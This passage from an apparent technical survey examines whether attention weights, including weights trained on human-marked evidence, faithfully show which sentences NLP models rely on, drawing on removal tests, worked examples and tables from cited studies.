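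The main part of their study measures mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They grouped the word vectors by attention rank, with the top-ranked vector from every text in one group, the second-ranked in another, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the network's output. For a BiLSTM with the same kind of attention as in Jain and Wallace's main experiments, the order of the groups by mutual information closely matched their order by attention. The agreement averaged 0.92 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more importance to the top ranks. Even in the adversarial classification networks, it fell by no more than 0.09.

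This agreement arises partly because the network computes its output from the weighted sum. A vector with a weight of 0.90 largely determines the output, so it is bound to contain a lot of information about it. The same would be true of any vector to which an adversary moved that weight. The groups also combine vectors from the whole dataset, so a high tau doesn't show that the ranking is right for a particular passage. Because the vectors already mix information from different words, Wen and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to connect the weights to the input text.

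Wen and colleagues found that networks with more even attention tended to have a lower tau, and they warn against ranking inputs by nearly equal weights. When they changed the softmax to make the weights more uneven, tau rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 combinations of network and dataset, but in only 20 of 27 for question answering. So if a version of Multee trained with BCE gives one sentence a weight of 0.46 and another 0.42, the difference is no basis for saying that the first mattered more.

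## How can a sentence affect the answer while receiving little attention?

A sentence with a low attention weight can still affect the answer if earlier layers copied its content into another sentence's vector, which Multee's design allows, or if its own vector is very large. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in transformers, and some have redesigned networks to make the weights more informative.

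### Two small calculations

Suppose a model represents each sentence as a single number, 1 for sentence 1 and 4 for sentence 2. One layer adds half of sentence 2's number to sentence 1's, which becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If a later layer then gives sentence 1 all the attention, the output is 3. Deleting sentence 2 from the passage lowers the output to 1, so sentence 2 supplied two-thirds of the original output despite having an attention weight of 0 in the later layer.

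A sentence with a large value vector can also affect the answer while receiving little attention, even without any mixing. Suppose sentence 1 has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1, while sentence 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 20. They contribute 0.9 and 2.0, so sentence 2 supplies 69% of the output with a tenth of the attention.

| | Mixing | Vector size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of sentence 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
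| Output for the full passage | 3 | 2.9 |
| Output with the weight of sentence 2 set to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Output with sentence 2 deleted | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, sentence 1 receives all the attention. Deleting a sentence's text shows the effects of both a large vector and mixing, while setting its attention weight to zero, as Serrano and Smith did, shows only the effect of a large vector.

### How far transformers mix words

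A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and each layer can add information from other tokens to that vector. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the original token remains at each position in BERT. They ran 408 short texts, averaging 58 tokens, through its 12 layers. For every vector, they computed gradients with respect to all the input tokens and converted the sizes of the gradients into shares that add up to 100%. The input token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

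Most of the influence on a vector in the upper layers comes from other positions. The original token still contributes more than an equal share, which would be less than 2%, and in the last two layers it was the largest contributor for about 70% of tokens. A linear transformation could also identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. But *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) cautions that a vector that can still be traced to a word may no longer represent the same information.

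These shares measure sensitivity, which can differ from how much each token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that gradients don't account for the size of the input. In the mixing example, the vector for sentence 1 changes by 1 for each unit of sentence 1 and by 0.5 for each unit of sentence 2, so the gradient shares are 67% and 33%. But sentence 1 contributes 1 and sentence 2 contributes 2, so their shares of the total contribution are 33% and 67%.

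Brunner and colleagues also found that mixing is mostly local. The nearest tokens contributed most at every depth, although distant ones gained influence in later layers. This partly supports using sentence weights, because mixing within a sentence doesn't move content out of it. But the sentences of the Kelsby passage average about seven words, so even a nearby token is often in another sentence.

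They proved a separate result about attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel within each layer. If a text has sufficiently more tokens than a head's vectors have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output, because some of the vectors are combinations of others. A MultiRC paragraph has about 14 sentences, fewer than the entries in a typical sentence vector, so this proof doesn't apply to a model with one weight per sentence.

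### Content that moves to punctuation

Large language models usually process text in one direction, so the computation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the period is therefore a natural place to store a sentence, since it is the first position where the whole sentence is available.

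*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, one attention head gathers the content of each option into the line break that ends it. A head in the next layer then compares the line breaks to choose a letter. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 66.3% with both heads. It fell to 24.4% without the first head and 25.6% without the second, about chance level. Scores on other tests of knowledge hardly changed.

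Someone reading the second head's weights word by word would conclude that the model chose its answer from a blank line break. Adding up the weights within each option would correct this, because the line break belongs to the option it summarizes.

That correction fails if content moves out of its sentence. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three small language models to answer questions from stated facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set selected vectors to zero in one layer at a time. In the last five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy stayed high even when only the question mark's vector was left. Its vector already contained enough information to answer the question, so the model no longer needed to attend to the sentences that supplied the facts.

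The result varied between models. Periods and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's layers, in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in none of Gemma's. Setting nearly all vectors to zero is also such a drastic change that it is open to the same objection as a removal test that leaves unnatural text. The experiment shows that a sentence's content can move outside that sentence, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

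A sentence that receives little attention may still affect the answer, even if the attention map looks orderly. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the token vectors were shuffled or noise was added to the attention scores.

### Vector size and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the second effect. A transformer head transforms each token's vector *x* into another vector, *f(x)*, before multiplying it by the attention weight α. They measured the token's contribution by the length of the result:

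‖αf(x)‖ = α‖f(x)‖

They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT and compared the lengths of the transformed vectors within each head. The standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean, so the 20-fold difference in the example above is much larger than usual. But in the head with the widest spread, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The difference mattered most for the special token that separates the paragraphs. It often received a lot of attention, but its vector tended to be short when its weight was high (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed much less than expected from its weight. For ordinary words, vector length and weight were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06). Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, so a name such as "Kelsby" would probably contribute more than "the" at the same weight.

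Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model by checking whether it could identify which source word corresponds to each translated word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using contributions, averaged over five training runs. Contributions therefore agreed better with human labels, which supports the measure's plausibility more than its faithfulness.

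Length still leaves out direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply the weight by two further factors:

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

Here *v* is the transformed vector, *o* is the output, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions always add up to 1. In the vector-size example, they are 0.31 and 0.69. If the value of sentence 2 were −20, the output would be −1.1 and the contributions would be −0.82 and 1.82, because sentence 1's vector would point in the opposite direction from the output.

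In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in these contributions when the first token of the text was excluded. Weights and lengths together explained 58%, and weights and directions 83%. These figures are for the output of each attention layer, not the model's final answer.

For a more direct test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse four language models became at predicting text. At every removal rate they tried, prediction suffered most when the tokens were ranked by contribution and least when they were ranked by raw attention. Like Serrano and Smith's test, however, this one leaves the text in place, so it doesn't measure the effect of mixing.

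This test excluded attention sinks, which are tokens, typically the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a very small vector, the whole passage shares the remaining 0.1 but may still supply most of the head's output. A sentence may then have a low weight only because the sink received most of the attention.

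### Making the vectors more distinct

If mixing makes attention hard to interpret, one response is to change how the network builds its vectors. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) starts from a problem that mixing can cause, which is that an LSTM, the one-directional form of a BiLSTM, often produces very similar vectors for different words. If two vectors have values of 10 and 11, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 10.1. Reversing the weights gives 10.9, a small change, so the weights are weak evidence of what determined the answer.

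Conicity measures how similar the vectors are by averaging the cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. It was between 0.43 and 0.56 on the four question-answering datasets, compared with 0.04 to 0.19 for vectors with random directions. Two modified LSTMs lowered conicity to between 0.05 and 0.22. The "Diversity LSTM" adds a penalty for high conicity to the training loss. The "Orthogonal LSTM" removes the part of each new vector that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones.

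| Dataset | Accuracy, plain LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, Orthogonal | Accuracy, no mixing | Gradient agreement, plain | Gradient agreement, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 42.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 33.2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| bAbI 3 | 47.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

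The last two columns give the average correlation between attention and the gradient importance of the input words. Accuracy stayed the same or rose on the bAbI tasks but fell by 4.9 and 8.8 points on CNN, the only one of the four datasets with real prose. The results for the second and third bAbI tasks are hard to interpret because all these models got about half the questions wrong, while similar networks in the study by Vashishth and colleagues got over 90% right.

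Mohankumar and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's ranked-removal test on the word vectors. On several text classification datasets, the plain LSTM's decision changed only after a large share of the vectors had been removed, while the redesigned networks' decisions changed after far fewer removals. In question answering, even the plain LSTM's answer changed quickly, because the model tended to attend to the answer word itself. The test therefore gives little evidence that the redesign made attention more faithful for question answering.

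The gradient correlations are better evidence because they link attention to the input words and rose on all four datasets. People also preferred the Diversity LSTM's attention maps in 99% of comparisons on the first bAbI task, but this measures only how plausible the maps look to people.

Distinct vectors can still contain content from the wrong sentence. Suppose a network swapped the vectors of sentences 1 and 3 before the attention step. The vectors would be as distinct as before, and erasing only the one with the highest weight could still change the answer. But a reader using the attention weights would attribute the answer to the wrong sentence.

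Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed the problem more directly. One of their methods penalizes the squared distance between the LSTM's input and output vectors for each word, so that the output stays close to that word. Another trains the network to predict masked words alongside its main task. They concluded that their methods make attention more credible as a faithful explanation, but they tested them only on classifying single texts.

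Removing all mixing would reduce accuracy too much. The "no mixing" network in the table processes each word alone, so its vector for "garden" can't include the information that Sandra went there, and it answers only 42% of the simplest bAbI questions correctly. Encoding whole sentences separately would preserve such facts. The question-answering model in *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) similarly encodes each document with the question, separately from the other documents, and combines them only when it generates the answer.

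To train the component that finds documents, Atlas scores each document by attention weight times vector length, averaged over heads, layers and tokens. The researchers report slightly better results than with their earlier method, which used raw attention scores. This is evidence that the scores are useful for finding documents, but it doesn't test their faithfulness. Encoding sentences separately can also remove context they need. For example, "Her brother keeps bees" doesn't reveal whose brother it is.

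### What a relevance loss leaves open

The attention-mass loss and BCE both compare the weights with the human marks, and neither depends on what the vectors contain. If annotators marked only sentence 1 in the mixing example, both losses would be 0, their lowest possible value, even though two-thirds of the output comes from the unmarked sentence.

The losses don't restrict vector size either. In the second example, the mass loss is 0.1. If training reduced sentence 2's weight to 0.01 and increased its value from 20 to 200, the loss would fall to 0.01, but the sentence would still contribute 2.0.

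Training favors these routes only if they help the network answer, because the answer loss is what rewards useful content in the vectors. They could help when an unmarked sentence offers a shortcut, or when a second marked sentence gets little weight under the mass loss. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), cited in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021), showed that models can even learn to assign little attention to text they still depend on.

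Meister and colleagues investigated whether peaked attention encourages mixing. They replaced softmax with functions that can set many weights to exactly 0, and used no relevance loss. On film reviews, sparser attention weights agreed less with the importance of the input words. They suggest that sparse attention may lead the network to spread information among its vectors.

Their direct measurements of mixing don't clearly support this explanation. They estimated how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the input words, and the spread was slightly narrower with sparse attention in five of six comparisons. They also tested only text classification tasks. To find out whether a relevance loss increases mixing in Multee, researchers could train versions with and without the loss and, in each, compare deleting a low-weight sentence with setting its weight to zero. If deleting the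 sentence changes the answer but setting its weight to zero doesn't, its content is reaching the answer by another route.

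## Does training attention on marked evidence make it a truer account?

A relevance loss moves attention onto the marked sentences, and several researchers have argued that it also makes attention a more faithful account of which sentences the model uses. This is hard to check because the usual test is whether attention falls on the right sentences, and the loss directly trains it to do so.

### A match that training guarantees

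The memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues was trained without labels for the relevant statements, so when it put its attention weight on them, that was some evidence that it relied on them. The same match is no longer evidence of reliance when a relevance loss has trained the attention to produce it.

Suppose a network relies on the marked sentences for half of all questions. Without a relevance loss, it puts most of its attention weight on them for 80% of the questions where it relies on them and 20% of the questions where it doesn't. A reader who sees most of the weight on the marked sentences can then raise the probability that the network relied on them from 50% to 80%. With a relevance loss, the 80% and the 20% might both rise to 95%. Most of the weight would then be on the marked sentences for almost every question, but seeing it there would leave the probability of reliance at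 50%.

The two hypothetical models of the Kelsby passage, for example, both put a total weight of 0.90 on the marked sentences, so they have the same relevance loss, although only one of them needs the sentence about Ruth Amsel. A model also may not use what people marked. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports removal tests on human-marked words in six datasets. The marked words were often neither sufficient nor necessary for the model's prediction, and the results varied greatly between models.

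The calculation above assumes that the network still relies on the marked sentences only half the time. Supporters of supervision can answer that training changes this figure too. If the relevance loss shifts weight away from the unmarked sentences, less of their content reaches the weighted sum, and the answer loss then trains the later layers to use what remains. The match between the weights and the marks would still not be evidence that the network relies on the marked sentences, but the training would be a reason to expect that it does.

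How well this argument holds depends on the network. If sentences reach the answer only as separate vectors in a weighted sum, supervision can largely stop the network from relying on unmarked sentences, as long as the weights also match the marks on new passages and the vectors for unmarked sentences don't grow to offset their small weights. Supervision can't ensure that the network uses a marked sentence, because later layers may ignore part of the sum. If earlier layers mix information between sentences, the vector for a marked sentence can also carry content from unmarked ones, so supervision is less able to stop the network from relying on them.

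Some evidence suggests that supervising attention affects more than the supervised weights. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained the top layer of a transformer to attend to words people had used to explain whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In the unsupervised layer below, the share of attention on the premise rose from 31.1% to 54.2%. The model also did substantially better on a set of hard examples that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong, which suggests that it was using the premise more. But these results concern the premise as a whole, not the marked words in it, and the lower-layer result is itself a measurement of attention.

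### One corpus where it worked and one where it didn't

Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness directly on two corpora. The Good-For/Bad-For corpus (GFBF) records whether one thing helps or harms another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the marked word is "hurt". The other corpus, MPQA, records positive, negative and neutral attitudes. Their network runs a BiLSTM over the sentence and combines the word vectors in a single attention step. They supervised the attention weights using the KL divergence from a target that divides the weight equally among the marked words.

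They masked each word in turn and took the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence most as the most influential. They then measured how hard it would be to find that word from the attention weights. Probes-needed is the word's rank by attention, so the best value is 1. Mass-needed is the total attention on the words ranked above it, so the best value is 0. (The printed formula for mass-needed adds 1, but the reported values are all below 1, so this is probably a slip.) If "Medicare" has the highest weight, 0.6, and "hurt", the most influential word, comes next with 0.3, probes-needed is 2 and mass-needed is 0.6.

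The results for GFBF separate the sentences that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong:

| Attention training | Probes-needed, correct | Probes-needed, wrong | Mass-needed, correct | Mass-needed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 8.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 sentences with marks | 2.06 | 3.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| All sentences with marks | 2.02 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

After training, the word whose masking had the largest effect usually ranked at or near the top by attention, and 100 marked examples were enough for most of the improvement. This is a gain in faithfulness because the test compares attention with the effect of masking, not with the human marks. The gain held even for wrong answers, where a match with the marks would be least informative.

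On MPQA, the trained attention was not faithful. The most influential word ranked 17th by attention on average, and the words ranked above it received 0.69 of the attention. Yet crowd workers found the trained attention more convincing. In about 700 judgments, they preferred it 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0% of the time. The rest were draws.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked passages explains the difference. Marked passages in GFBF average fewer than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and often include words the network doesn't need. In one sentence, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over", although "dissatisfaction" alone is enough to identify the attitude. The loss then trains the network to attend to "over" as well. Zhong and colleagues recommend marking only the minimum set of words that determines the answer.

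Superfluous words are probably only part of the explanation. If attention had landed on a five-word marked phrase that included the influential word, that word would have ranked fifth at worst. The average rank of 17 suggests that the influential word was often outside the marked phrase, or that attention missed the phrase on new sentences. MPQA was also the harder task. When a relation was known to exist and the network only had to classify it, accuracy with trained attention was 68.7% on MPQA and 88.7% on GFBF. Retraining with shorter MPQA marks would test the explanation, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

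Zhong and colleagues also give no faithfulness scores for untrained attention on MPQA, so the training may have improved the weights there without making them good. Their comparison with chance doesn't settle this. They treat a mass-needed of 0.5 as the random level and call weights that score higher systematically wrong, but that level is right only when attention is nearly even. If one word in a 20-word sentence has 0.9 of the attention and the influential word is equally likely to be any of the 20, mass-needed averages about 0.9. The untrained weights on GFBF may therefore have been unrelated to the influential words rather than systematically wrong. Their rank score of 17 is also what chance would produce in sentences of about 33 words.

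The lesson about concise marks is fairly encouraging for sentence weights, because MultiRC questions typically have only two or three marked sentences. But Zhong and colleagues expect their method to work best when the hard part of a task is finding a few decisive words. They expect less from it when the task depends on how words combine, because attention reduces that combination to a weighted sum. Questions that require combining several sentences pose the same difficulty.

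### Explanations that people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, studied weights on whole sentences. Their networks encode each sentence of a film review separately, then use the weighted sum of the sentence vectors to classify the review as positive or negative. One network learned its weights only from the reviews' labels. The other learned from 1,800 annotated reviews to predict the probability that a person would mark a sentence as evidence, and used that probability as the sentence's weight. On 200 test reviews, the first network was 88.5% accurate and the second was 90.0% accurate.

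Crowd workers saw each review's label and the three sentences that each network weighted most heavily, and chose the set that better supported the label. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43.5% of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20.5%, and rated the two equal for 36.1%. They also preferred the unsupervised network's sentences to three random ones, by 57.2% to 15.7%.

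Like the human study by Sydorova and colleagues, this test measures plausibility, because the workers judged only how well the sentences supported a verdict. A network trained to find the sentences that people choose as evidence should score higher than an unsupervised one, whatever it relies on for its predictions. In the paper's example of a positive review, the supervised network selects "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the unsupervised one selects a remark about New York society. The first is a better reason to call the review positive, but that doesn't show which sentence influenced the network's prediction.

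Strout and colleagues also noticed that in reviews both networks got wrong, the supervised network's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while the unsupervised network's more often supported the correct one. An explanation that makes a wrong answer look reasonable may be more faithful, since something in the text presumably caused the mistake. They rightly call this evidence inconclusive. Their accuracy figures imply that only about nine reviews were in this group.

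Because the networks encode each sentence separately, they are unusually well suited to a removal test. Deleting the three sentences with the highest attention weights and measuring the change in confidence would have compared the faithfulness of the two sets of weights with very little extra work.

### Better answers don't show that reliance has moved

Higher accuracy after supervision doesn't show that a model relies on the right evidence. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on MPQA, training the attention raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%, while teaching the network to predict the marks as a separate task raised it only to 63.0%. Supervising the attention clearly changed what the network did, but the weights remained a poor guide to the words it relied on.

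The gains in accuracy are also unreliable. Kamp and colleagues used a BCE loss to train the last-layer attention of four small transformers to match the marked words. They used 14 versions of six classification datasets, covering argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, entailment, and the presence of certain phrases or names. The table shows how many versions had a higher F1, averaged over three training runs, and in how many of those a 95% interval also excluded a decrease.

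| Model | Average F1 rose | Consistent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Supervision improved results consistently in 10 of 56 combinations. BERT gained most at detecting arguments about topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, which process text in one direction, gained nothing on either version of that task. Pythia and ModernBERT improved most on hate speech when a word counted as marked if any annotator had chosen it. Gains were mostly smaller when only words chosen by all annotators counted. This is some evidence against marking very few words, though it concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness.

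Kamp and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained attention was faithful. Their sufficiency scores describe the human marks and the original models, not the supervised weights. A lack of improvement in accuracy is also ambiguous. They point out that a model may gain nothing because it already relied on the marked words, or lose accuracy because supervision steers it away from a shortcut that worked.

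In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) investigated whether training a model to attend to marked words makes it rely on them more. They trained a transformer to judge the sentiment of film reviews and supervised the attention in its top layer. They then estimated each word's importance with several other methods not used in training. If the model had come to rely more on the marked words, those methods should have ranked them higher too.

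The scores below measure how well each method's ranking agrees with the marks. A random ranking scores 50 on average, and 100 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. Attention rollout combines the attention of all layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the top layer. ALTI and DecompX also trace the words' contributions through the layers, but use more of the network's calculations.

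| Ranking method | No supervision | Top-layer attention supervised | Top-layer attention, strict | Rollout, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

Supervising the top layer more than doubled the score for top-layer attention, but the ALTI score rose only a little and most of the others didn't change. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the loss only in the layer where it applied, and kept using other words in the lower layers. The model's accuracy on reviews from other sources still rose slightly, so greater reliance on the marked words, at least as these methods measure it, can't explain the improvement.

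In the "strict" versions, training had to keep the relevance loss close to its lowest achievable value. This made little difference when the loss applied only to the top layer. When it applied to attention rollout, which depends on every layer, all the methods shifted towards the marked words. The opposing argument therefore seems right in principle, because supervision can change what a model relies on if the loss covers enough of the computation. But relying more on the words that people marked lowered the model's F1 by about 1.5 to 3 points across the test sets.

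These methods only estimate reliance, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than a removal test. The experiments also cover only one pretrained model and one task, in which the marks come from sentiment labels on phrases. Multee differs from this transformer because its sentence weights scale the vectors in the final sum instead of being one of many attention calculations. However, the mixing in its lower layers and the unscaled vectors at its cross-attention join would still let Multee, too, use information from sentences with low weights.

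### Removal tests on supervised attention

Some later studies did delete the words with the highest attention. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues supervised a single attention head of BERT and compared the resulting model with earlier models trained on the same dataset. In *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), Vargas, Valem and colleagues used evidence that experts had marked in clinical trial reports to supervise the attention of a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query.

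In the table, overlap is the share of texts in which more than half of the words that are highlighted or marked are both highlighted and marked.

| Model and attention | Overlap with marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, unsupervised | 0.167 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| BiRNN, supervised | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, unsupervised | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
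| BERT, supervised (earlier method) | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, supervised (Eilertsen and colleagues) | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Retriever, unsupervised | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.207 |
| Retriever, weak supervision | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Retriever, stronger supervision | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

BiRNN is a recurrent network similar to a BiLSTM. In Eilertsen and colleagues' BERT model, overlap with the marks quadrupled, but comprehensiveness fell slightly. Supervision changed comprehensiveness by no more than 0.03 in any of the comparisons. If attention had become a much better guide to the words the models depended on, deleting the top-ranked words should have lowered the models' confidence considerably more.

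Sufficiency improved in the retriever and in the newest BERT model, and both papers describe their supervised attention as more faithful. But sufficiency could improve even if the model depends on the same words as before when it reads the full text. People tend to mark phrases that make sense by themselves, so attention trained on those phrases will select text that supports a prediction on its own.

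Some of the comparisons are loose, because the unsupervised BERT results come from earlier work and raw comprehensiveness scores from different models aren't strictly comparable. The retriever also did worse on the main task with supervision. The share of relevant passages that it ranked first fell from 20.2% to 19.0% with weak supervision and 17.5% with the stronger setting.

### What is known about question answering

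All these tests concern classification or retrieval. In reading comprehension, *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports that deleting the sentence with the highest attention from plot summaries dramatically reduced accuracy. The paper presents this as proof that the models focus on the correct sentence. The result is good evidence that the sentence mattered, although a person who tried 20 such questions without the answer sentence also got only 55% right. The experiment shows how simple a sentence-level test can be, but it didn't compare attention with and without training on marked evidence.

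Recent work trains language models to attend to evidence mainly because it improves their answers. *EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small model to each question before the model answers it. The model first selects the chunks of a long text that most help it predict the words of the question. A KL loss then moves attention in one layer towards those chunks, and the model answers from the full text. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the HotpotQA score rose from 30.4 to 36.6. Training on the same chunks as ordinary text gave only 30.5, so the gain came from supervising the attention and not just from extra exposure to the chunks. However, the model chose the chunks itself, without human marks, and the reported experiments compare answer scores without testing the effects of deleting the evidence.

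The study closest to the missing test used questions about images. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models by rewarding correct answers. In one version, they added a loss, applied only when the answer was right, that moved attention towards the image regions marked as supporting the answer. On 1,000 new examples, they masked either the marked region or another region of the same size and shape. In a separate test, they left the image intact and suppressed attention to one region or the other in the supervised layer.

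| Test and model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, marked evidence affected | Accuracy, control region affected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, rewards only | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 53.8 |
| Masking, with attention loss | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Suppression, rewards only | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| Suppression, with attention loss | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 6.1 |

The model trained with the attention loss depended more on the marked evidence, by 11.4 points in the masking test. This is the strongest support for the view that supervision can change which sentences a model relies on, not just its attention weights. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the attention on random regions, and average accuracy on three benchmarks fell to 76.2, below the level without any attention loss. This suggests that the model could not satisfy the loss without affecting its other computations,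 since random targets should otherwise have done little harm.

However, the suppression results limit what a reader can learn from the weights. Masking the marked region lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 71 points, but blocking attention to it in the supervised layer lowered accuracy by only 8. Most of the information from that region must have reached the answer through other layers, so Hu and colleagues don't treat the supervised attention as a complete causal account. Their test also measures only reliance on the marked regions, so it doesn't establish whether the model relied most on the regions with the highest weights for each question.

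### A test for trained sentence weights

No one appears to have published a comparable removal test for a text question-answering model whose attention was trained on marked sentences. Multee and MultiRC would be suitable for one. The test would require training at least three versions of the network several times each: one without a relevance loss, one with BCE and one with the attention-mass loss. A fourth version, trained with randomly chosen sentences marked as evidence, would show how easily the network can satisfy the loss without relying on the sentences it attends to.

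For each new question, the experimenters would run a leave-one-out test on the sentences of the original text, before any software replaces the pronouns. A 14-sentence paragraph needs only 15 runs per answer choice, including one with the full text. Deleting pairs of sentences as well would detect information repeated in two sentences.

If a model gives marked sentences high weights and also relies on them, the weights will look faithful on average even if they contain no information beyond the marks. To separate the weights from the marks, the analysis would have to compare sentences with the same label, which is a stricter test. If the weights are faithful, deleting a marked sentence with a weight of 0.90 should change the answer more than deleting one with a weight of 0.06. Deleting an unmarked sentence with an unusually high weight should likewise change it more than deleting other unmarked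 sentences.

A separate program that predicts the marks from the text, without access to Multee, would be a useful baseline. If its predictions were as good as Multee's weights at identifying the sentences whose deletion changes Multee's answer, the weights might still be accurate, but they would show only which sentences look like evidence. A reader could learn that without looking inside the network.

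## Does it help if the model may read only the sentences it selects?

A relevance loss moves attention towards the marked sentences, but the model can still read the rest of the passage. A stricter approach is to have one part of the model select sentences and pass only those to the part that answers. If the answering part never receives sentence 5 of the Kelsby passage, it can't use that sentence's information about wooden cases. Researchers call this hard selection. A network like Multee instead uses soft weights, which give every sentence some weight.

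Many question-answering models use a third design, which predicts an answer and a list of evidence sentences side by side from the same text. Users see the same kind of output as with hard selection, an answer with a few sentences listed under it, but only hard selection restricts what the answer can depend on. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small networks, so their scores are out of date, but what each design guarantees doesn't depend on network size.

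### Evidence predicted beside the answer

Yang and colleagues released HotpotQA with a baseline model of the side-by-side kind. Its lower layers read the question and all ten paragraphs. A small classifier uses the vectors at each sentence's first and last positions to predict the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact. Training adds a binary cross-entropy loss for these predictions to the answer loss. The two tasks share the lower layers, but the answer need not come from the sentences the classifier picks.

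Yang and colleagues' model had an answer F1 of 56.2 without the evidence classifier. Adding the classifier raised it by about two points, to 58.3, while giving the model only the supporting facts to read raised it by nearly 11 points, to 67.0. Yang and colleagues thought their way of using the labels was probably not the best.

*Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) combines this design with hard selection of whole paragraphs. The system ranks the ten paragraphs and keeps two, and it kept the right two for 91.4% of questions. BERT then reads the question and both paragraphs together. One component picks the first and last words of the answer, while another scores every sentence as evidence. The evidence scores affect the answer only by helping to decide whether it should be "yes", "no" or a piece of the text. The answering component therefore can't read the eight discarded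 paragraphs, but it can read every sentence in the other two, including those with low evidence scores.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined how often a model's answer and its listed evidence disagree. They found "silent facts", which the model uses but doesn't list, and "unused facts", which it lists but which have nothing to do with its answer. They measured the problem by checking whether the answer appeared in the listed sentences and by testing the effect of deleting up to four listed or unlisted sentences. Their Select & Forget model predicts the evidence first, then sets the vectors of all other sentences to zero before it answers.

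| | Side-by-side model | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 |
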